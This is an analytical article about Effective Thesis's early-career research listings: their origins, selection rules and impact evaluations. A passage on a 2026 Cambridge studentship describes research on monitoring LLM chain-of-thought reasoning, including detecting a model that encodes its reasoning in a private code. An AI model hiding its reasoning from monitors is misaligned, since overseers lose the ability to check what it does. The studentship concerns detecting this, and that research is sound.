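# Effective Thesis's newsletter and databases of research opportunities

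## What are Effective Thesis's research opportunity listings, and why were they made?

Effective Thesis is a non-profit organisation that encourages university students to choose their thesis topics, and later their research careers, by how much the work could improve the world. It recommends particular fields and problems, which it calls research directions, including AI safety (the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm), biosecurity and animal welfare. From 2021 it also built four lists for people at the start of a research career: a newsletter of openings, a database of possible supervisors, a database of PhD funding and a public board of opportunities. By then it had advised students on topics for four years, and had learned that students who found a good topic often still had harder problems to solve.

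### From a list of topics to coaching

According to Effective Thesis, David Janku founded the project in July 2017 with early support from Daniel Hnyk and members of the Czech EA Association, though Janku gave the month as June in his second-year update (2019). Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The project took its principles from EA and also borrowed from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice guided by similar principles.

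Jan Kulveit, another member of the Czech association, suggested the original idea, which was for Effective Thesis to collect topics from research organisations within effective altruism and post them on a website where students could filter them by discipline. Most European universities require a dissertation, and students put hundreds of hours into it, but many struggle to find a topic. In *Effective Thesis project review*, Janku and Kulveit (2018) reported that after almost a year, 12 students were working on these topics. The team had put in about 1,500 hours, with a budget of £5,400. They also reported that the research organisations had little time to propose topics, that many of the proposals were too big for a master's or even a doctoral thesis, and that it would be difficult to find an advisor for many of them. A Google grant worth $10,000 a month in free advertising had not brought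 in any students who wanted to work on one of the topics.

So in 2018 the project moved to individual coaching. A volunteer coach, usually a researcher from the effective altruism community, talked a student through the options, typically in one call of about an hour. Janku also came to expect less of the theses themselves. By 2019 he thought influencing what students worked on afterwards was more valuable than producing theses that a charity or policymaker could use, partly because many organisations did not seem ready to take such help from students.

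Greg Colbourn, a private donor, paid for the first phase. In August 2018 the EA Grants programme funded a test of the coaching, and the EA Meta Fund later made a grant as well. A July 2021 grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund allowed the staff to grow to about three full-time equivalents, including a manager for the new newsletter. By July 2022 the project had received nearly $250,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, which comprises several of the movement's grant-making funds, and $15,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *Effective Thesis*, an entry on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. The money and the list of recommended research directions both came largely from the effective altruism movement.

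### The four listings

The Early Career Research Opportunities Newsletter (ECRON), also called the opportunities newsletter, started in October 2021. Staff and volunteers searched for openings such as jobs, internships, prizes and scholarships, and emailed a selection to subscribers. It grew out of a more informal service, already running in November 2020, in which volunteers passed on research openings to a Facebook group of Effective Thesis's students. In July 2021, Effective Thesis's *Impact Evaluation* (2021) was still asking whether to offer this search to people who did not want coaching.

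The supervisor database dates from the same month as the newsletter. It is a restricted list of academics who might supervise an undergraduate, master's or doctoral thesis in one of the recommended research directions. Students who had received coaching got access automatically, and others had to apply. Effective Thesis did not introduce students to the academics, but it did tell them how to approach one.

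In March 2022, Effective Thesis added the funding database to an announcement of new services first published in November 2021. The database was open to anyone and listed funded PhD programmes, university scholarships, and grants from non-profits and foundations. According to Effective Thesis's *PhD Funding*, it differed from similar lists by leaving out sources irrelevant to the recommended research directions.

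The opportunities board's launch date is the least certain of the four. The board was a public web page, called the *Early Career Research Opportunities Board*, that listed early-career research openings and had a link for visitors to suggest more. The page has no launch date, and the board isn't mentioned in the November 2021 announcement, its March 2022 update, or *Activities and Impact Evaluation*, Effective Thesis's review of its work up to June 2022, which covers each of the other three listings. It therefore seems likely, but not certain, that the board launched after mid-2022.

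### Why a topic was not enough

The argument for the listings starts with the choice of thesis topic, which "can influence the rest of a researcher's career", according to Effective Thesis's *About Us*. Yet universities offer little help with this choice. The organisation regards the PhD as the critical moment. Writing for Effective Thesis in June 2020, Janku called it a "lock-in point" in many disciplines, after which a researcher finds it harder to change direction. Earlier theses also matter on this view, because many students base their PhD topic on their master's thesis. If this is right, an hour of advice at the right time could change what a researcher works on for decades.

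But a student whom a coach has persuaded of a topic cannot yet work on it. Janku said as much in the same 2020 post, where he compared his project with other ways of influencing which research gets done. The limitation of giving people information and motivation, he wrote, was that it supplied neither supervision nor money. (He added that most researchers have government funding and a good deal of freedom in what they study, which makes the limitation less serious for people who already hold a post than for those looking for one.)

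In one of Janku's examples, a master's student in mathematics came to Effective Thesis in 2018 already intending to work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. He needed a supervisor rather than topic advice, and could find nobody suitable at his university, so his coach supervised him. He later co-authored a paper on alignment and applied for PhD programmes in AI safety. Coaches cannot supervise everyone, however, and in the 2020 post Janku was already considering lists of potential supervisors for each research direction.

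Each listing addresses one such obstacle. The supervisor database was for students who knew which problem they wanted to study and lacked only a supervisor. The funding database was for people whose PhD programme came without a stipend or who were doing independent research. The newsletter, and later the board, was for students looking for a first position. An internship or a small grant lets a student find out whether research suits them and gives them something to show the next selection committee.

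How much a list helps depends on why the student is stuck. If the right supervisor or grant exists and the student has never heard of it, a list solves the problem with little effort. If a field has too few supervisors or funded places, a list mostly changes who gets them. Effective Thesis's documents focus mainly on the first situation. That focus is reasonable for a student at a university where nobody works on AI safety, but less so for a student already surrounded by people who do. In 2020, Janku made a similar point about the coaching, observing that people highly involved in effective altruism could often find equally good advice in their own circles.

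### Redirecting researchers, not recruiting them

In its 2022 evaluation, Effective Thesis said its main audience was people already heading for a research career. It hoped to change which problems they worked on, rather than to increase the number of researchers. This approach is attractive partly because universities have far more research posts than effective altruist organisations do, so a student who switches topics within academia can spend a career on the new topic with funding from outside effective altruism.

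This plan requires the organisation to recognise future researchers in advance. Its 2021 evaluation includes figures on earlier applicants who had graduated or submitted their thesis at least a year before. Of those who had said when applying that they wanted to become researchers, 33% were still on course for a research career after twelve months, compared with 6% of those who had said they did not. Stated intention was therefore a useful signal, but a noisy one, since 40% of the would-be researchers were no longer on course and the position of the rest was unclear.

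The newsletter fits the plan less well than the two databases do. People looking for a PhD supervisor have mostly decided on research already, unlike those who apply for a summer internship to see whether they like it. If an intern stays, the field has gained a new researcher rather than redirected an existing one. Effective Thesis counted the chance to test one's fit as a benefit in its own right and does not seem to have seen a conflict, but these newcomers make the newsletter's effect harder to judge by the organisation's own standard.

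### Does an early topic decide a later one?

Everything above depends on the claim that the choice of a thesis topic has lasting effects. The 2021 and 2022 evaluations both cite *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution* (Jia, Wang and Szymanski, 2017) as "some evidence" that researchers tend not to diverge much from their initial topic.

The study uses articles that appeared in the journals of the American Physical Society between 1976 and 2009. These carry standard subject codes, which sort physics into 67 main topics. Jia and colleagues took the 14,715 scientists with at least 16 papers in the collection and compared each one's first eight papers with the last eight. For each set of eight they calculated how much of the work fell under each topic, which gives a list of 67 numbers, or vector. They then measured the change of interest, J, by the angle between the two vectors:

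J = 1 − (g_i · g_f) / (‖g_i‖ ‖g_f‖)

Here g_i is the vector for the first eight papers and g_f the vector for the last eight. J is 0 if the two sets of papers cover the same topics in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no topic in common. A physicist who starts by dividing their work equally between two topics and ends up working on only one of them scores about 0.29.

Most scientists changed little. The share of scientists falls exponentially as J rises, so complete changes of field are very rare. Jia and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared sets of six or ten papers instead of eight, used adjacent runs of papers, looked at scientists who published at similar rates, and compared equal periods of time.

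This is convincing as a description of physicists, but it does not show that an early topic causes a later one. If every physicist had a settled taste, formed before their first paper, that determined both their early and late work, J would also be small for most people. In that case, a coach who talked a student into a different thesis topic would change little beyond the thesis, because the student's later work would still follow their original taste. Jia and colleagues only observed what people published, so they could not tell these two possibilities apart. That would require comparing students with similar interests who ended up on different topics more or less by accident, e.g. because a preferred supervisor had no room.

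The sample also somewhat overstates persistence, because it contains only people who stayed long enough to publish 16 papers in one society's journals. A physicist who left after a few papers to work on AI safety would not appear in it. The sample also doesn't include theses. The first eight papers may include work from the PhD, but they can also include work from well after it.

Another of the study's findings fits poorly with the idea of a lock-in point. Scientists were more likely to return to subjects they had studied recently than to those they had studied long before. When Jia and colleagues shuffled the order of each person's papers, large changes of interest became rarer than in the real careers, which means that scientists moved away from where they began as their careers went on. They usually moved to a neighbouring subject and seldom went back. Jia and colleagues modelled this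 as a random walk along a line where nearby points share most of their topics. The starting point matters in this model because moving it would move the whole path, but that is an assumption, and the model's good fit to the data cannot establish that real careers work the same way.

There are still decent reasons to believe in some causal effect. Jia and colleagues mention in their introduction that promotion and grants reward a steady stream of papers, which is easiest to keep up on an established agenda, and that accumulated tacit knowledge and peer recognition make it hard to change direction radically. If these are what keep researchers on the same topics, a supervisor and a funder may matter as much as the topic, because they help a student acquire the skills and reputation that later become hard to give up. This would strengthen the case for the listings, but the study did not test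 it.

Effective Thesis's follow-up of its own students gives more direct evidence of cause, because it asked them what had changed their plans. For the 2021 evaluation, the organisation sent a survey to about 100 people and received 15 replies. Of the 12 people who answered the relevant question, 4 said Effective Thesis accounted for more than half of the influence on a change in their career path. The organisation thought it had too little data to draw conclusions.

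## What do the listings include, and how are entries chosen?

Effective Thesis published some of its rules for choosing entries, mostly in 2021 and 2022, and explained the newsletter more fully than the other lists.

### From a volunteer's search to a subscriber's inbox

Volunteers did much of the searching for the opportunities newsletter. According to Effective Thesis's *Get Involved* page, they scanned "the EA and academic ecosystem" for openings relevant to its students and added them to a database. When Effective Thesis advertised for more volunteers in November 2021, it said they would learn to use Airtable (an online database program), automation and advanced Google searches. Volunteers could focus on a research direction that interested them or in which they had contacts. Current students were especially welcome because the work overlapped with looking for their own next position.

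An early Effective Thesis staff list has two people on the team that searched for openings, one with a background in psychology and the other studying European policy on biodefence and military AI. A paid manager later ran the newsletter, but in mid-2022 the organisation had only four volunteers across all its services, who together contributed about a quarter of a full-time post. With so few people, the team also needed outsiders to tell it about openings, so it invited messages from anyone who ran research internships, was hiring for junior research jobs or wanted collaborators. By September 2025, the six roles on Effective Thesis's *Volunteer Opportunities* page no longer included searching for openings.

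Subscribers received only a selection from the database. On its sign-up page, *Sign up to hear about early career research opportunities*, Effective Thesis said it would "hand-pick" openings and send those "likely to be a good fit for you". It did not explain whether staff matched openings to each subscriber or only chose them with early-career researchers in mind.

The volunteers' role description and past newsletter issues would probably settle this, but neither seems to be available online in 2026. They might also show how volunteers handled doubtful cases and how many openings they found but left out. Only a short set of published criteria remains.

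### The published tests

In the November 2021 announcement, Effective Thesis set three conditions for openings in the newsletter: they had to be for research, fall within one of the recommended research directions, and suit students or early-career researchers with up to two years of professional experience. The first condition was the strictest. Effective Thesis said it would "only" share research opportunities but would "focus on" the early-career group, which left room for an occasional opening for someone more experienced.

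The listings included jobs, internships, scholarships and other funding, awards, conferences, seminars, reading groups, calls for papers and offers of collaboration. The commitment required ranges from a free evening to a move to another country. This range is useful to students who are still unsure about research, since they can join a reading group before they apply for an internship. Reading groups don't usually produce any research, so the listings used the term fairly loosely, and an opening presumably qualified if it helped someone to learn, do or present research in one of the recommended fields.

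The fields come from Effective Thesis's *Recommended Research Directions*, a list that links to profiles written for students in particular disciplines. Its headings include AI safety, biosecurity, animal welfare, global health and wellbeing, and improving decision-making. An internship in cancer genetics, for example, would not meet this criterion, however good it was, unless someone could connect it to one of the headings.

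### How the other lists differ

Visitors can filter Effective Thesis's *Funding database* by the same research directions, and it had 53 entries in mid-2022. By default it shows only open calls, but visitors can change the filter to include closed ones. Many scholarships reopen every year, so a closed call can show a student what to prepare for. Visitors can also email suggestions for new entries. Effective Thesis recommends that people new to the subject first read its introduction to PhD funding and its advice on applications, and it links to guides for particular countries.

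The supervisor database lists academics rather than openings. Effective Thesis included those who it believed "could be a good fit" to supervise students in its research directions. Its team compiled the list, with contributions from students and others. Academics could nominate themselves, and anyone could recommend one. Users could report changes through a feedback button, according to the log-in page, *Potential supervisors database*. These reports can help keep the list current as academics move, retire or fill their student places.

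In January 2026, Effective Thesis's *Potential supervisors* page still said that successful applicants for access to the database who had not had coaching would receive a password by email. Effective Thesis asks users not to share the password so that it can track who has access. Applicants do not have to be writing a thesis. On *Apply for our other services*, the organisation also invited applications from people with other projects in its research directions, but it directed those who wanted a mentor rather than a formal supervisor to its coaching. It also shared the database with the organisers of several research training programmes.

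Between the database's launch and mid-2022, 87 people applied for access independently of the coaching. Effective Thesis granted access to 59. It turned down some of the other 28 and asked the rest for more information, mainly because they did not seem interested in the recommended research directions. The figures do not show how many of the 28 eventually got access. Effective Thesis seems to have screened applicants for their interests rather than their academic record.

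Students then contact the academics themselves. In *Finding the right PhD supervisor*, Effective Thesis advises them to find out early whether an academic is taking new students, read some of their recent work, and send a short email with a clear request near the beginning. If there is no reply, it suggests sending one reminder about a week later and then moving on. It also advises students to check whether the university allows informal discussions before an application, since some do not.

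Effective Thesis suggests that a supervisor's expertise in the method a student wants to learn may matter more than their knowledge of the topic, provided they are open to it. A student interested in AI safety might therefore do better with an excellent machine learning researcher who has never worked on safety. The database could easily omit that researcher, because it lists academics chosen for their fit with the recommended directions. But Effective Thesis presents the database as one of several places to look, along with university department pages, recent papers and current PhD students.

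Effective Thesis published no selection rules for the opportunities board. The board probably used criteria similar to the newsletter's, because both were for early-career research openings, but this is a guess.

### A studentship and an editor's job

Two vacancies from 2026 illustrate how the newsletter's tests would work, though there is no evidence that Effective Thesis listed either.

One listing is a doctoral position in the University of Cambridge's engineering department, advertised on 1 May 2026 as *PhD Studentship in Monitoring and Increasing LLM Safety*. LLMs are large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. The student will begin with a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. Developers and users would like to read this reasoning to check what the model is doing, but that only works if the words mean what they appear to mean.

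The university offers a choice of two opening projects. In one, the student paraphrases the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning and compares its final answers with those it gives when the reasoning is unaltered. If the answers get worse, the model was probably using the original wording in a way that paraphrasing doesn't preserve, such as a private code, and the student then looks for the cause. In the other project, a person, or a language model standing in for one, reads the chain of thought and tries to predict the final answer. The accuracy of the predictions measures how transparent the reasoning is, and the student can also use it as a reward when training the model.

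The studentship is clearly research, and it falls within AI safety as Effective Thesis understands the field. The university says the student could use mechanistic interpretability, which means working out which algorithms a neural network has learned. Neel Nanda recommends that subject to students in Effective Thesis's *Mechanistic interpretability* profile, which he wrote in February 2023. The career stage also fits, since applicants need a first degree in engineering or a related subject, or must expect to have one by the start date. Experience of software development or research on language models is desirable but not required. The studentship therefore passes all three tests, and it would also belong in the funding database because it covers fees and living costs for students from any country.

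Speed matters for a newsletter because some deadlines are short. The university would consider applications for this funding until 30 July, but anyone who wanted to start in October also had to apply for admission by 14 May, less than two weeks after the advertisement appeared. If volunteers had taken a fortnight to find it, subscribers could only have applied to start in January.

The other vacancy was for a newsletter editor at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco. According to the *Newsletter Editor* advertisement, reposted around May 2026, the editor would choose, write and edit the stories and publish a weekly issue for readers without a technical background. The job meets the Effective Thesis newsletter's criteria for field and career stage, because it concerns AI safety and the jobs site labelled it entry level. But it fails the strictest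 criterion, because the editor would report on research rather than do any.

The job could still be a good one for someone who wants to work on AI safety. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, a separate list with a broader scope, included it under "AI safety & policy" and described it as a way to build skills and learn about the field. The decision would have been closer if the editor had been expected to review new papers in depth for researchers. A volunteer might then reasonably have compared the job to a reading group, which Effective Thesis did accept, and accepted it too.

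### Quality, ranking and the choice of fields

The tests show whether an opening is relevant but give little indication of whether it is good, and Effective Thesis published no scoring system for quality. The Cambridge studentship passes even though its advertisement does not name the supervisor, and Effective Thesis itself advises that a supervisor's skills, availability and relationship with the student can make a significant difference to a career. The staff who hand-picked openings may well have considered such things, but subscribers could not tell. They would have been wise to treat an entry as a lead to investigate rather than a recommendation.

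The listings also have no stated ranking between fields, which is surprising. Effective Thesis's *Finding an impactful research direction* cites work by 80,000 Hours to argue that some problems are many times more valuable to work on than others, and that choosing the best area could multiply a person's impact by ten to a hundred. If differences that large remain among the recommended directions, an opening's field would usually matter more than anything else about it, and a list that put an AI safety internship beside a global health one without ranking the fields would omit the most important comparison. Effective Thesis reasonably responds that it is not committed in advance to any particular problem, and that people who do not share all its views can choose the area that best fits their own values. A student's aptitude also matters. Still, the lack of a ranking leaves the hardest part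 of the decision to the student, or to a coach if they have one.

The choice of entries also depends on how Effective Thesis chose its research directions. It used a framework that the foundation Open Philanthropy proposed and that 80,000 Hours and the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, developed further. Its three criteria are importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is how much solving the problem would improve total welfare, now and in the future. Neglectedness concerns how much difference extra people and money would make, which tends to be more where few people already work on the problem. Tractability is whether more research would be likely to lead to progress. A problem can still be worth choosing if it scores well on only two of the criteria.

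These criteria apply to whole problems rather than individual openings. Even when few people work on a problem, hundreds may apply for the one well-known internship in it. The successful applicant then adds only the difference between their work and that of the person who would otherwise have got the place. None of the newsletter's published tests accounts for this.

The framework also rests on values that not every student holds. Effective Thesis counts the welfare of people and animals equally, regardless of where they live or their species, and includes those who do not exist yet. This is largely why research on the long-term future and animal welfare scores so highly. A student who gives less weight to future generations might still choose AI safety because of harms expected within their own lifetime, but would have less reason to trust the overall selection of fields.

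## Did the listings help students find positions, funding or supervisors?

A few students found fellowships, grants and, in one case, a PhD supervisor through the listings. It is hard to say how many, because almost all the evidence comes from the evaluation that Effective Thesis carried out on its own services in June and July 2022. The newsletter and the supervisor database were then about eight months old, and the funding database about three. The evaluation has no results for the opportunities board.

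### How Effective Thesis collected its evidence

Effective Thesis sent a survey to everyone who had used one of its services between June 2021 and June 2022, and to earlier coaching applicants who finished their thesis in that year. Of the 549 people surveyed, 97 replied (about 18%). Staff also interviewed people and searched public lists of fellows, prize-winners and grant recipients for names they recognised from their own records. Searching these lists can find only successes. Staff asked the people they found how much Effective Thesis had influenced them.

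People who had benefited from a service were probably more likely to answer the survey. To allow for this, Effective Thesis calculated a separate response rate for "engaged" users, which was 21.6%. It counted newsletter subscribers as engaged if they had clicked at least one link since February 2022, and coaching students if it had connected them with at least one expert. This adjustment excludes people who signed up and then lost interest, but it doesn't correct for those who used a service, got little from it and ignored the survey for that reason.

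There was no comparison group either. To estimate its counterfactual value, meaning the benefit people would not have had without the service, the organisation asked them how likely they would have been to get the same benefit elsewhere. Few people can answer that reliably. Effective Thesis could have made a random half of new subscribers wait six months for their first newsletter and then compared the two groups, though with so few subscribers it could have detected only a large difference.

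### The newsletter

The newsletter had the best results of the three. It had 293 subscribers in mid-2022, and about 158 of them (54%) had clicked on a link between February and June. About half of the 47 subscribers who answered the survey had applied for something they saw in the newsletter.

Some of these applications succeeded. Subscribers won places on summer research fellowships run by SERI and CHERI, the Stanford and Swiss existential risk initiatives, which work on threats to humanity's survival. Others received grants, including early-career funding from Open Philanthropy for a master's degree. The newsletter also led to a job at the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and helped a student find the research group where they would complete their thesis. Effective Thesis gave these as examples and didn't say how many people succeeded in each way or how many applied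 and failed, so a success rate can't be calculated.

The survey gives a rough lower bound on how many subscribers applied for something. Half of the 47 respondents, or about 24 people, said they had applied, which is 8% of the 293 subscribers. That is surely too low, since some non-respondents must have applied too. If everyone who clicked a link was as likely to apply as the respondents, and nobody else applied, then about 79 subscribers (27%) applied. The true figure is probably between the two.

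Of the respondents, 67% said they had heard about most of the openings in the newsletter only through it. This surprised Effective Thesis, which had expected subscribers to see many of them in other newsletters, and which took the result as a sign that the service was filling a niche. The result is decent evidence that the newsletter told people about openings they did not know of. However, subscribers with a good list have less reason to look elsewhere, so some might have found the same openings without it. Some respondents said the newsletter saved them time in their search, and for them the benefit may have been a few hours saved rather than a fellowship they would otherwise have missed.

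Respondents who rated the newsletter poorly said they were not interested enough in the openings to apply, or did not think they were a good fit. When Effective Thesis asked which research opportunities people wanted to see more of, the most common answer was research internships. This may point to a shortage of places rather than of information. The organisation was considering its own internship programme, in which supervisors from its database would work with selected students for three to six months, but had not started work on it.

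### The funding database

By mid-2022, visitors had clicked on the database's 53 entries 251 times, an average of fewer than five clicks per entry. The most popular entries were Open Philanthropy's early-career grants and the Long-Term Future Fund, which both support work meant to improve the long-term future. Because the database was open to everyone, Effective Thesis did not know who had used it.

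Effective Thesis gave two rather different accounts of how much its database helped people get funding. In the summary of its evaluation, it said the database had helped at least four people, and possibly seven or more, get funding from a source they would not otherwise have known about or applied to. Later, it reported that eight survey respondents had applied for funding listed in the database, but that most of them thought they would have heard about it anyway. It said the database "did not provide much counterfactual value" for this group.

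A third piece of evidence came from the funders whose entries had received the most clicks. Effective Thesis contacted them and learned that at least seven applicants had heard of them through its website. Three received money, one from the early-career programme and two from the Long-Term Future Fund. This is better evidence than the survey in one respect, because the funders knew who had been successful. But applicants who heard of a grant through the website might have heard of it anyway, especially when it is among the best-known grants in effective altruism.

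The evaluation does not explain how staff arrived at "at least four". It also reports that four of the people whom Effective Thesis believed it had helped most mentioned being put in touch with funding. Adding the three whom the funders reported would make seven, which may be where the higher figure came from, though this is a guess. If so, the total could include people who heard about a grant from a coach. Jin Qian, a PhD student working on the treatment of wild animals in China's food systems, heard about the Animal Welfare Fund this way, and it then paid for her separate project on wild animal advocacy. She said she probably would not have heard of the fund otherwise, which is good evidence for coaching but not for the database.

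According to the funders' evidence, three people found grants through the website and received them. It is unknown whether any of them needed the website to find the grants.

### The supervisor database

Of the 25 survey respondents with access to the supervisor database, two had found someone in it. One found a PhD supervisor and the other a mentor for work unrelated to a thesis. Respondents rated the database as moderately useful overall, but few thought Effective Thesis had given them help they could not have got elsewhere in finding a supervisor. The organisation called this "striking", since the database was meant to help people find supervisors.

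Effective Thesis estimated that the 25 respondents were 6% of those with access, so roughly 400 people had access in all. Many had received it automatically with their coaching and may never have opened the database. Others had probably not finished looking, because many PhD programmes admit students only once a year. Two matches after eight months is a weak result, but it could have improved with time. Respondents valued the career advice and the wider network more than any help with supervision. Effective Thesis suggested that this might be because it sent new users advice on choosing and approaching a supervisor, or because the same people were using its other services.

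The database seems to have worked better for people running research programmes. SERI, CHERI and CERI, a similar initiative in Cambridge, used it to look for mentors for their fellows, and reported finding between 5% and 30% of the mentors they needed. That would be between one and six mentors in a programme with 20, so a single programme may have benefited more from the database than all 25 survey respondents together. This is plausible because supervising a summer project is a much smaller commitment than supervising a PhD, and an academic may be more willing to answer an organiser than an unknown student. Effective Thesis did not report how many mentors each programme needed, so the total could still be small.

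### From nine people to 135

Effective Thesis also estimated how many research careers it had changed across all its services. It called a person a high-impact case if it believed it had strongly influenced their path and that path looked promising, judging by the importance of their topic and their aptitude for research. Short-term cases were people who had, for example, changed topic or found a mentor. In long-term cases, the influence was still visible a year or more after the help.

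Effective Thesis based its estimate on nine short-term cases among people who had applied between June 2021 and June 2022. It multiplied nine by five, because about a fifth of engaged users had answered the survey, and then by three, because a third of the people it had helped had a thesis due before June 2022. The result was 135. In the past, 19 of 36 short-term cases (about 53%) had turned into long-term ones, so it expected 71 of the 135 to do the same. Dividing its spending of about $160,000 by these totals gave about $1,200 per short-term case and $2,250 per long-term one.

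Rounding accounts for a little of this. With the actual rates of 21.6% and 33%, the calculation is

9 ÷ (0.216 × 0.33) ≈ 126

and about 67 of these would last. The assumptions matter far more.

Multiplying by five assumes that engaged users who did not answer were as likely to be high-impact cases as those who did. Effective Thesis had assumed close to the opposite in its 2021 evaluation, which had 44 replies from about 104 people. It warned then that "one should not extrapolate results to the whole sample" and guessed that there was "little impact hidden in the non-responding cases". Effective Thesis acknowledged in its 2022 evaluation that 135 is "perhaps still a bit inflated" for this reason, but did not estimate by how much. If the 2021 guess was right, the 2022 count should not be multiplied by five at all.

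The factor of three is also doubtful. Effective Thesis said it used the factor because it sends people its form when their thesis is due, so those with later deadlines could not yet have reported anything. But it sent the 2022 survey to everyone who had used its services that year, and 40 of the 72 coaching applicants who replied had not yet submitted their thesis. It may have used two forms and taken cases from only one of them. If not, many of the people the factor was meant to account for had already had a chance to answer. Some of them may still have become high-impact cases later, so a factor of one would probably be too low.

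The table gives the result under each combination of these assumptions. All rows use a conversion rate of 53%, and all but the first use the unrounded rates.

| Assumption | Short-term cases | Lasting cases | Cost per short-term case | Cost per lasting case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Thesis's estimate | 135 | 71 | $1,200 | $2,250 |
| The same, without rounding | 126 | 67 | $1,270 | $2,400 |
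| Adjust for non-response only | 42 | 22 | $3,840 | $7,280 |
| Adjust for later theses only | 27 | 14 | $5,870 | $11,100 |
| No adjustment | 9 | 5 | $17,800 | $33,700 |

The conversion rate is a bit high as well. Five of the 36 earlier cases were people whom Effective Thesis had not previously recorded and added only when it found that its influence on them had lasted. They could not have counted as failures. Of the 31 people it had recorded before knowing how things would turn out, 15 became long-term cases, which is 48%. (The number of late additions is itself uncertain. Another part of the evaluation implies four rather than five, which would explain why Effective Thesis reported 16 new cases in its summary and 15 in the main text.)

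Effective Thesis described its cost figures as an upper bound because it could not trace people who used its website without getting in touch. That would be right if 135 were a safe minimum, but it is closer to a maximum for the people it could trace. Its broader conclusion, that the benefits were worth much more than the money, is less sensitive to the count. It assumed that each lasting case meant a couple of extra years of research on an important problem, and two years of a researcher's salary would usually cost more than even the $33,700 in the last row. This argument is weakest in assuming that a typical case adds two years of research that nobody would otherwise have done, because the evaluation has no data on that.

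### Coaching or the listings?

Effective Thesis did not divide the nine cases, or the $160,000, between its services, so none of these cases can simply be credited to the listings. Among the 15 new cases in the main text, eight people mentioned help with choosing a topic or research direction, eight mentioned internships, jobs or other research opportunities, and four mentioned funding, with some mentioning more than one. Some may have heard about these opportunities from a coach rather than the newsletter.

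One anonymous student in the evaluation applied for a fellowship that their coach had suggested, and got in. The student was taking a master's degree in mathematical logic and computer science, and held a scholarship reserved for the top 0.5% of students in Germany. They were already interested in AI alignment, and said the supportive community at Effective Thesis had encouraged them to pursue it. The fellowship, PIBBSS, brings people who study intelligent behaviour in natural and social systems into research on AI safety. The student gave Effective Thesis ten out of ten for help with finding research opportunities, and estimated an 80% chance that they would not have got this help elsewhere.

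The newsletter might have told the student about the same fellowship, but a coach who knew their background could also say that it suited them and that they should apply. For a student who doubts whether they are good enough, that encouragement may matter more than the information. The 80% figure is the student's own guess about what would have happened without Effective Thesis. Someone with such a strong record who was already interested in alignment might well have come across the fellowship within a year or two.

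The survey cannot separate the services statistically either. Of the 97 people who replied, 72 had applied for coaching and 47 subscribed to the newsletter. These add up to 119, so at least 22 of the newsletter subscribers, nearly half, had also applied for coaching. If they said that Effective Thesis had helped them find new opportunities, they could have meant either service.

Stephen Casper, who went on to a PhD in technical AI safety at MIT, told Effective Thesis in an interview that it had helped him most during his undergraduate thesis by connecting him with a few people to whom he could later send a proposal or draft for comments. He already wanted to study how to attack and interpret neural networks. A database can list such people, but it can't introduce students to them.

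Another of the organisation's cases shows how hard it is to value even a clear success. Koen Schoenmakers discovered Megan Palmer's laboratory at Stanford on the Effective Thesis website, and recognised it when an internship there came up. He thought this had probably earned him a few extra points in the interviews. But he told Effective Thesis that the impact was hard to judge, because "I don't know which candidate I beat out". He later worked on biosecurity with the same researchers, received funding from Open Philanthropy, and then accepted an offer to do a PhD in moral psychology at Harvard. The internship clearly helped his career, and he thought it had helped him get into Harvard. Its effect on biosecurity also depends on how much he contributed to the field before he left.

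### Figures since 2022

Effective Thesis planned to repeat the evaluation every year, and to ask people in the next one whether its services had harmed them. As of December 2026, no later evaluation of the listings appears to be public. A shortage of staff may be the reason. According to Christoph's *Database of the Most Impactful Research Questions by Discipline and Cause Area*, a lack of funding forced the organisation to shrink from 5.5 full-time equivalents to 1.75 after mid-2023.

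The figures Effective Thesis has published since then mostly count people. In a fundraising post that was on the EA Forum by December 2024, it reported giving individual guidance to more than 500 students and influencing at least 200 theses through its resources and coaching. By April 2026, it said it had supported more than 2,000 students. One of its pages of success stories lists students, including Casper, by name and thesis title, but doesn't credit the newsletter or either database for any of them. The most recent rating measures satisfaction with a different service, an eight-week course called the Accelerator, and doesn't show what participants did next. Effective Thesis reported that an earlier group of participants gave the course 9.5 out of 10 when asked how likely they were to recommend it.

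There is little outside evidence to compare with this. The closest is a funder's assessment from before the newsletter and the databases existed, which Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues (2021) published in a report on grants by the EA Infrastructure Fund. Michael Aird, who assessed the application for the fund and also commented on the 2022 evaluation, recommended giving Effective Thesis $239,200. He called its work and impact up to then "decent but not amazing", thought its record reasonable for such a small budget, and said that any further funding would depend on its progress.

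## How useful are the listings now as a way into AI safety research?

Web pages for all four listings were still online at some point between December 2025 and March 2026. It is much less clear how well Effective Thesis maintains them. The organisation now mainly promotes a course, supervised projects and individual advice. People looking for a first position in AI safety can also use other lists, some of which are clearly active.

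### What a student can still use

The supervisor database is probably the most useful of the four today. Effective Thesis was still inviting applications for access on 12 January 2026, and its log-in page was still online on 5 March. Academics change jobs less often than vacancies close, so the entries could help even if nobody has edited them for a year or two. Students should still check whether an academic has moved before writing to them.

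Effective Thesis's funding database was still online and open to anyone on 28 December 2025, but its filter for open calls works only if somebody keeps the dates current.

In September 2025, Effective Thesis was still recommending its opportunities board in *Our services* to students looking for internships, jobs and conferences. The board's page was online on 6 January 2026, but it is unclear whether it had any current openings by then.

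The opportunities newsletter is the least certain. On 21 March 2026, Effective Thesis still had the sign-up form on its old website, with the same promise of regular searches, but it is unknown whether subscribers still receive anything.

Effective Thesis's home page, *Make your thesis matter*, advertised none of the four listings in May 2026. This is weak evidence that they have closed, since organisations use their home pages for whatever they most want people to apply for. A student can check in a few minutes whether the board and the funding database are still active by looking for a deadline that has not passed.

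### From openings to topics and supervised projects

In December 2024, Effective Thesis still named the opportunities newsletter among its services, but it invited readers to subscribe to a different one, the Topic Discovery Digest. On its *Topic Discovery Digest* page of November 2025, Effective Thesis offers subscribers thesis topics, research tools, articles and courses, but does not promise openings.

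A third newsletter, Effective Thesis's *Future Researchers Newsletter*, comes closer. In December 2025, its page listed seven benefits of subscribing, the last being updates on "1-on-1 coaching, open opportunities, and more". These opportunities may be mostly Effective Thesis's own programmes. Both newsletters are for students with a thesis to write, including those who do not plan a long research career. That is a wider audience than the future researchers Effective Thesis was trying to reach in 2022. Neither newsletter is a good substitute for a regular email of research vacancies.

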